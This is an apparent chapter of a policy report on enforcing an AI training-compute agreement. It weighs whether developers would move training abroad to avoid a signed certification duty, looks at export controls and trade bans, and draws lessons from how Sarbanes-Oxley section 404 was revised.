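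In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because its attorney general was examining the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. The episode had little to do with AI safety rules. OpenAI denied any plan to leave. In October, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he would not oppose the restructuring and that OpenAI's concessions included a commitment to remain in California. The talk of leaving may have been a bargaining tactic, with no real intention to go.

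During the debate over SB 1047 in August 2024, OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that the bill applied to developers doing business in the state, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its offices. The governor vetoed the bill, so OpenAI's prediction was never tested.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and no large developer is known to have left California because of it. This is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a criminal duty, since the law's maximum penalty is a $1 million fine on the company. The location of the computers matters little to such a law. None of the six largest sites in Epoch AI's figures is in California, because developers had already gone to other states for land and power, but SB 53 still covers developers based in San Francisco.

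Some owners carry out threats to move their companies. Elon Musk said in May 2020 that he would take Tesla's headquarters out of California after a county closed Tesla's factory during the pandemic, and in 2021 he moved it to Texas. The factory stayed in Fremont, and Tesla opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023. If an AI developer did the same, its legal address would move but most of the work would remain, so it matters a great deal whether a duty depends on the developer's legal address or on where it does the work.

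### Duties that follow the company

The narrow clause in the worked case has no territorial limit. The signer certifies that the list contains every reportable run "that the developer completed that year", which includes runs in Johor or Abu Dhabi. A developer that moved only its runs would still need a signed certification, and a signer who knowingly left out the foreign runs would commit a crime at home.

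American chip controls already depend on where a company's parent is based. The Commerce Department confirmed on 31 May 2026 that its licence requirement covers subsidiaries of companies based in China and other embargoed countries, wherever those subsidiaries operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains the guidance. The November rule also depends on the location of the "ultimate parent", so a Chinese group can't avoid it by using a Singapore subsidiary.

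Treaty drafts are vaguer. Article IV of the draft published for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires each party to prevent forbidden training by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Lawyers could dispute whether an American company's training run in a country outside the treaty falls within American jurisdiction. One added sentence could settle this by covering runs that a company based in a member country carries out or pays for anywhere.

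There are three main ways to avoid such a duty: the developer can move its parent company abroad, its founders can start a new company abroad that hires the old staff, or a foreign partner can train the model and sell it back. Rules based on nationality can help prevent the second. Since 2022, American controls have restricted what US citizens and residents may do to support advanced chipmaking in China, and the Commerce Department adjusted those limits in October 2023, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. But frontier teams are international, so such rules would miss many of their members.

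Home governments also try to control companies that have already moved abroad. *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* (Kam, 2026) reports that Beijing demanded in 2026 that Meta reverse its purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. China has more informal power over its founders than most parties would have over theirs. A prosecutor in an ordinary democracy needs evidence, and neither the prosecutor nor the verifier's inspectors can get the logs of a training run in a non-party. The agreement could address this by allowing a party's developers to train only at sites that admit inspectors, whatever country the site is in.

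### Chip rules against non-parties

The draft by Scher and colleagues relies first on export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, then on sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort on direct action to disrupt a dangerous project. It also offers benefits to countries that join, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues think these would bring in nearly every state once the United States and China had joined. They are less confident about a partial agreement. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before the next country did.

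The American rule of November 2026 controls rented computing by requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk puts the threshold at about 760 H100s, and the worked case's 16,000 chips are about 21 times that. The duty also falls on data-centre operators and covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre won't answer questions about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Parties could adopt the same design against any developer that left to avoid certification.

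The rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips has several weaknesses. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) casts doubt on whether existing law lets the Commerce Department regulate a foreign company's computing service, since the department had backed a bill to give it that power and Congress had not passed it. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, which could lead to disputes about what a cluster is being used for. Smuggling is another problem. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

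Political will may matter more than any of these. The previous American attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The next administration announced that it would not enforce the rule before companies had to comply, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). ChinaTalk also questions whether the Commerce Department will enforce the new rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council directed. It estimates that every ten percentage points of China's rented computing that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. A partly enforced rule would therefore still have some effect, but a developer choosing where to move would notice the gaps in enforcement.

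American controls also do not restrict the movement of AI data, as Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the data-centre company GDS, pointed out to Asia Times. A developer could therefore train a model abroad and bring it home over the internet.

### Closing the market to models trained outside

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to enforce common standards. An international organisation would certify countries rather than individual firms or projects. To qualify, a country would have to adopt the standards in its own law and enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries of goods whose supply chains "embody AI", and could also refuse to sell them chips. American aviation regulators similarly rate foreign countries' safety oversight, and airlines from a country that fails can't add American routes.

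Certifying countries gives host governments a reason to care about evasion. If Malaysia sheltered one developer that had moved to escape the rules, its electronics exporters, which employ far more people than a data centre does, might lose access to the markets of participating countries. The American rule contains a milder version of this threat. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and its responses could include import restrictions.

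The ban would be easy to enforce against a chatbot that a developer sells openly under its own name, but much harder to enforce against a car whose software engineers used a forbidden model to write part of the code, because nothing in the finished car would show this. Anyone can copy a model once its developer has published the parameters. Customs officers would have to rely on suppliers' statements about which models they had used, and somebody would have to certify those statements. Trading partners would probably challenge a broad ban under world trade rules, and the parties would have to defend it as a security measure.

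The ban doesn't have to block every product to discourage relocation. A frontier developer earns its money from large, visible customers, such as companies that pay for access and governments with procurement rules. It would lose many of them even if small products got past the ban.

### One developer's decision

Suppose one of the ten developers sells $10 billion of services a year, $8 billion of it in the parties, and loses 30 cents of profit for each dollar of lost sales. Suppose also that each day of research delay costs it $3 million. These numbers are invented, as are the delays estimated earlier, which ranged from 11 days a year under the narrow clause with sign-off prepared in parallel to 92 under the broad clause with every run waiting. With $2 million a year added for the signer's pay, insurance and paperwork, the 11-day version of the duty costs the developer $35 million a year.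 The 92-day version costs about $279 million, including $3 million for the same items.

The calculation favours moving in one respect, because it assumes that the duty stops at the border and that moving the six reportable runs abroad would end its whole cost. Six 73-day runs take 438 days on one 16,000-chip cluster, so the developer needs two clusters to finish them within a year. Together they draw about 42 megawatts. At Stargate's price per megawatt, a new site of that size would cost about $2.4 billion, including chips. The developer can use its old chips for other work, so only part of this is a loss, say a fifth, or $480 million. Moving 200 people at $500,000 each adds $100 million, and 90 days of disruption adds $270 million. The total is $850 million, or $170 million a year over five years.

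Moving training abroad would save a developer money only if the duty cost more than $170 million a year, or about 56 days of delay. A developer that prepares sign-off in parallel stays well below that under either clause. If every run has to wait for sign-off, the cost exceeds the threshold even under the narrow clause.

Moving abroad to avoid the narrow clause costs more than complying with it, whatever a lost day is worth. At $30 million a day, ten times the first guess, the duty costs $332 million a year and moving costs $656 million. Moving also loses more days, since 90 days of disruption spread over five years is 18 days a year, while the duty takes up 11.

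The answer changes if a willing host has spare capacity. Suppose a non-party has empty data halls with power, which the developer can fill with its own servers at the same price as at home. The disruption falls to 15 days, 20 people move, and no chips are wasted. Moving then costs a total of $55 million, or $11 million a year.

| Version of the duty | Yearly cost of the duty | Yearly gain from moving to a new site | Yearly gain from moving to a ready host | Loss of party sales that cancels the ready host's advantage |
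|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow clause, sign-off in parallel | $35 million | –$135 million | $24 million | 1.0% |
| Broad clause, sign-off in parallel | $78 million | –$92 million | $67 million | 2.8% |
| Narrow clause, runs wait | $236 million | $66 million | $225 million | 9.4% |
| Broad clause, runs wait | $279 million | $109 million | $268 million | 11.2% |

If another country is ready to host training, moving is profitable even under the narrow clause, the mildest duty, as long as nobody responds. But losing 1 per cent of sales in the countries party to the agreement would cancel the gain, and a few government contracts could account for that much. Under the harshest version, the developer would have to lose about a ninth of its sales in those countries before staying became the better choice.

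Such a host is quite plausible. The bank Natixis estimates that Chinese owners or tenants account for 32 per cent of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Business Times. If the November rule drives some of those tenants out, their landlords will need others quickly. In one cost model that Natixis cites, an operator who borrowed most of the money for a cluster of B200 chips breaks even only if tenants use it about four-fifths of the time.

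The same rule would make an American developer an especially attractive replacement. Shipments of advanced chips to those four countries and Brazil now need a licence, but US-based recipients are exempt if the supplier reports each month (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). An American developer could therefore fill a data hall in Johor with its own servers more easily than a Malaysian company could.

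A certification duty that applied to the parent company wherever it trained would close that route. The developer could keep its American headquarters and the exemption, but its signer would still have to list the runs in Johor. If it moved its headquarters to Malaysia to avoid certifying, it would lose the exemption and need a US government licence for every new chip it wanted there.

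## Adjusting the duty once it is in force

A duty that follows the parent company abroad makes moving training less attractive, but it also makes the signer's job worse. Some candidates will turn the post down because they would have to vouch for runs in Johor as well as at home, perhaps on machines that a landlord's staff operate. Most remedies for one of the four side effects worsen another, so the parties should expect to revise the duty once they see how signers and developers respond.

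### Where the remedies conflict

A party could go further and keep its citizens liable wherever they work. A signer who moved abroad with the company could then still be prosecuted at home, which gives founders a reason to stay. But signing would become riskier for citizens than for foreigners, so citizens may refuse the job. The developer could instead appoint a foreigner, who might fly home before a trial. Requiring all signers to live in a party's territory, whatever their nationality, would help.

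The narrow clause gives developers 30 days to report an error after finding it. Allowing 180 days would reassure signers, but 16,000 chips can complete a training run at the limit in 73 days, so a developer could train two more models before the verifier learned of a hidden run. A dishonest company would also have six months to prepare a false account of when it found the error.

Requiring the signer to be someone who controls the chips keeps companies from hiring a figurehead to sign. But that person often has the most to lose, and may also have a say in where the company trains its models.

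| Remedy | Refusal to sign | Needless declarations | Slower research | Relocation | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine the signer for needless declarations | Worse | Better | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Allow 180 days for corrections | Better | Better | Slightly better | Little change | Weaker |
| Register near-limit runs without a signature | Better | Better | Slightly worse | Little change | Slightly weaker |
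| Require a signer who controls the chips | Worse | Worse | Little change | Worse | Stronger |
| Apply the duty to the parent company's runs everywhere | Slightly worse | Little change | Little change | Better | Stronger |
| Keep citizens liable abroad | Worse for citizens | Little change | Little change | Better | Weaker if a foreigner signs |
| Exempt small developers | Better | Better | Better | Little change | Weaker |

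The last row weakens deterrence because a large developer could pay an exempt company to carry out a run.

### A fine in the worked case

Under the narrow clause with a register, the ten signers list about 87 runs in the first year. Of these, 57 are above the limit and 30 are near-limit runs that the engineers overcounted. Suppose the parties object to the 30 and fine the signer $20,000 for each, which the company does not reimburse.

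Each signer makes about three needless declarations a year, so the fines come to $60,000. To avoid these fines, a signer can order an independent recount of every listed run and drop any run that falls below the limit on the recount. If the recount is also right 95 per cent of the time, it removes nearly all the needless declarations, along with about three of the 57 real ones.

| | No fine | Signer pays the fines | Signer orders recounts |
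|---|---|---|---|
| Signed declarations | 87 | 87 | 56 |
| Needless ones among them | 30 | 30 | about 2 |
| Reportable runs missing from the list | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Examinations left for the register | 113 | 113 | 144 |
| Added yearly cost to each signer | – | $60,000 | $17,000 to $146,000 |

The $17,000 is based, as before, on prosecutors charging one honest omission in 1,000 and a charge costing the signer $50 million. But a prosecutor who finds one of the dropped runs will find both the original count and the recount, and it will look as though the signer chose the lower one. If that raised the chance of a charge to 1 in 100 for those runs, the recounts would cost the signer more than the fines would.

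The verifier gains 31 examinations, which raise its chance of picking out a run hidden in the register from about a fifth to about a quarter, but three more reportable runs go missing from the signed list. That is a poor trade for a verifier that could already examine all 87 declarations. The fine hardly affects research, because the recounts happen after training, and it is far too small to make a developer relocate.

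### How regulators corrected section 404

Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, on the assessment and audit of financial controls, is a well-documented case of a duty being corrected after it took effect. In its final rule of June 2003 (Federal Register, 2003), the SEC estimated that supplying the criminal certificate under section 906 would take two hours per report, while management's assessment of controls would take 383 hours a year.

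The SEC estimated that the assessment would cost each company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's attestation. It had revised an earlier estimate that eight commenters called far too low. The new figure was a three-year average that assumed the work would fall by 75 per cent after the first year, which implies a cost of about $182,000 in year one.

Companies underestimated the cost too. Financial Executives International, a professional association, surveyed 217 companies and found that they had spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year. That was 39 per cent more than the $3.14 million expected in a survey the previous July, according to Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates*. Staff, consultants and software alone came to $3.06 million, about 17 times the SEC's implied first-year figure. That ratio exaggerates the SEC's error, because the surveyed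 companies had average revenues of $5 billion, while the SEC's figure covered companies of all sizes.

Costs then fell more slowly than either had expected. According to Accounting Today, the average fell 16 per cent in the second year, to $3.8 million, about half the drop companies had anticipated. Accounting Today's *Poll* reports a further fall of 23 per cent, to $2.9 million, in 2006. The magazine CFO gives $1.7 million for 2007 but warns that the survey's respondents differed from year to year.

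In mid-2007 the SEC issued guidance that told managers to concentrate on the controls most important for preventing a serious misstatement. It also approved a new auditing standard that let auditors adapt their tests to a company's size, drop unnecessary procedures and rely more on others' work. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, assured a House committee that the changes would lower costs for small companies, according to Accounting Today.

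The SEC (2009) surveyed companies about eighteen months later. Among those that needed an auditor's attestation, the average cost had fallen by 19 per cent, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Some of this fall would have happened without the reforms, because companies were already getting better at the work. To partly separate the two effects, the SEC's economists compared companies at the same stage. Companies in their second year of attestation paid significantly less after the reforms than second-year companies had paid before, which a company's own experience can't explain. For companies in their first year, the fall in total cost was not statistically significant. A working paper by William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson, which the SEC cites, did find a difference for first-year companies in audit fees alone, which rose by 54 per cent on first compliance in 2007, compared with 91 per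 cent in 2006.

Cox's promise to small companies is harder to confirm. Their average cost fell from $769,000 to $690,000, but only about 100 of them gave usable answers, so the drop could be chance. The reforms don't seem to have harmed investors much. Most of the 30 lenders, analysts and other users of financial statements interviewed by SEC staff thought the benefits of section 404 had not changed substantially over time.

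Congress exempted the smallest companies, whose audit fees had taken nearly nine times as large a share of revenue as those of the biggest. From 2010, companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares no longer needed the auditor's attestation. SEC staff then studied companies between $75 million and $250 million and found no specific evidence that the savings from exempting them too would justify the loss to investors, as Claims Journal (2011) reported. According to the law firm Cooley, the staff also concluded that the 2007 reforms had reduced the burden on these companies, and found no conclusive link between attestation and the number of companies going public.

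Congress nevertheless exempted newly listed companies from attestation in 2012, for up to five years, and the SEC exempted companies with low revenue in 2020. In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring attestation only from companies with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* reports that this would exempt about 81 per cent of companies, with 6.5 per cent of the market's value. Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework* estimates that the SEC could adopt the rule as early as the first half of 2027. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected in a letter to the SEC that Congress had designed the 2012 exemption as a temporary "on-ramp" and that the proposal would make it the permanent default.

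The evidence on whether exempt companies' accounts got worse is mixed. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), established exempt companies made material corrections at an average rate of 2.5 per cent a year from 2014 to 2016. The rate was 2.7 per cent for the next size up, which needed an auditor's attestation, and 4.0 per cent for newly listed exempt companies, which are generally younger and might make more errors with or without attestation. In 2021 exempt companies made up 49 per cent of companies and made 77 per cent of all corrections, but 60 per cent of those corrections came from shell companies set up to buy other businesses. The saving from the exemption is clearer. In GAO's sample of 98 companies that lost it, the median rise in audit fees that year was $219,000, or 13 per cent.

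An exemption for small AI developers would be riskier than the one in the 2026 proposal. The companies that the proposal would exempt hold little of investors' money, but a small developer that rents 16,000 chips can do the same training run as a large one. American exemptions from attestation have also only grown since 2010. If the parties do exempt small developers, they should make the exemption expire unless they vote to renew it.

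### Records to start before the duty

The SEC did not estimate the economic effect of its 2007 reforms when it made them. Its later survey asked companies what they had spent before and after, but many had kept no separate record. Auditors typically do not itemise the attestation fee either, so GAO had to use the rise in total fees as a substitute. An AI agreement can avoid this problem if developers start keeping records several years before the duty takes effect. Albuquerque and Zhu could show that the fall in investment began before Sarbanes-Oxley only because their data started years earlier.

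Legislators could pass an AI certification duty hurriedly after an accident, and there might be little warning, so it would be sensible to begin the records now. Romano (2004), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, argues that Congress passed that law's governance provisions, including executive certification, as emergency legislation amid a falling stock market and ignored the research available at the time. She would make these provisions optional, but that would not work for an AI agreement, because a developer hiding a run would opt out.

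Nobody can count declarations before an agreement exists, so the agreement should run for its first year with unsigned declarations. Any jump when signatures begin would then be more likely to come from the signature than from the computing limit. The parties could also draw lots to choose five developers to sign a year before the other five. Albuquerque and Zhu could make a similar comparison because the SEC gave small companies a later deadline than large ones.

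| What to record | Change that suggests a side effect | What else could cause it | Clause to revise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers who leave each year | Four or more of the ten leave, while executives of similar rank who don't sign stay | Better offers from rivals; a merger | The mental state; protection for signers who refuse |
| Days to fill the post | Over 60 days at two or more developers, and longer than for similar posts | A shortage of qualified people | The rule on who may sign |
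| Price of insurance for the same cover | Rises faster than at other technology companies | Shareholder lawsuits; an AI accident | Any private right to sue, then the mental state |
| Signed declarations per reportable run | Above 2, when about 1.5 is normal | Unclear counting rules; more runs near the limit | The counting method, then the protection for honest register entries |
| Days a run waits after its chips, code and data are ready | Rises when signatures begin, especially for runs below 10^25 operations | Chip shortages; security pauses | The list of inquiries; a rule that no run waits for a signature |
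| Share of frontier computing in non-parties | Rises faster than before, and developers based in parties are using it | Cheap power; growth of non-parties' own developers | The reach of the duty abroad, then the chip rules |

The thresholds come from the worked case, and real parties would set their own. With only ten signers, chance matters a great deal. If 15 per cent of technical chiefs leave in an ordinary year, three or more of the ten will leave in nearly one year in five, and four or more in about one year in twenty. Comparing signers with executives who don't sign matters for the same reason, and the parties can do this inside each company because every AI developer has senior engineers who don't have to sign.

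The parties should also prefer records that developers can't easily inflate, since a developer that dislikes the duty has a reason to exaggerate its costs. The SEC's economists could check only one item in their survey, audit fees, against official filings. Departure dates, insurance invoices and the start times of computing jobs are easier to verify than estimates of staff hours. The share of computing abroad is the least precise measure because outside estimates of a site's power are rough, and it would probably miss one developer's 21-megawatt run.

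The measures are more useful together than separately. If needless declarations rise while insurance prices stay flat and signers stay in their posts, the signers probably aren't afraid, and the counting rules are more likely to be the problem. Narrowing the offence would then weaken deterrence without fixing it. If signers leave and premiums rise while the number of declarations stays the same, personal risk is the more likely cause, and better counting rules won't help much. If only the smaller runs are waiting longer, the developer's own lawyers are probably reviewing work that the agreement doesn't regulate, and the verifier can confirm in writing that it doesn't.

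The parties should revise one clause at a time where they can. In 2007 the SEC's guidance to managers and the auditing standard changed within weeks of each other, so it's unclear from the fall in total costs which change saved more. With ten developers and yearly certificates, it could take two or three years to see the effect of a single revision. If signers are resigning at several developers at once, the parties shouldn't wait that long, and they could suspend prosecutions for honest errors while they rewrite the clause.
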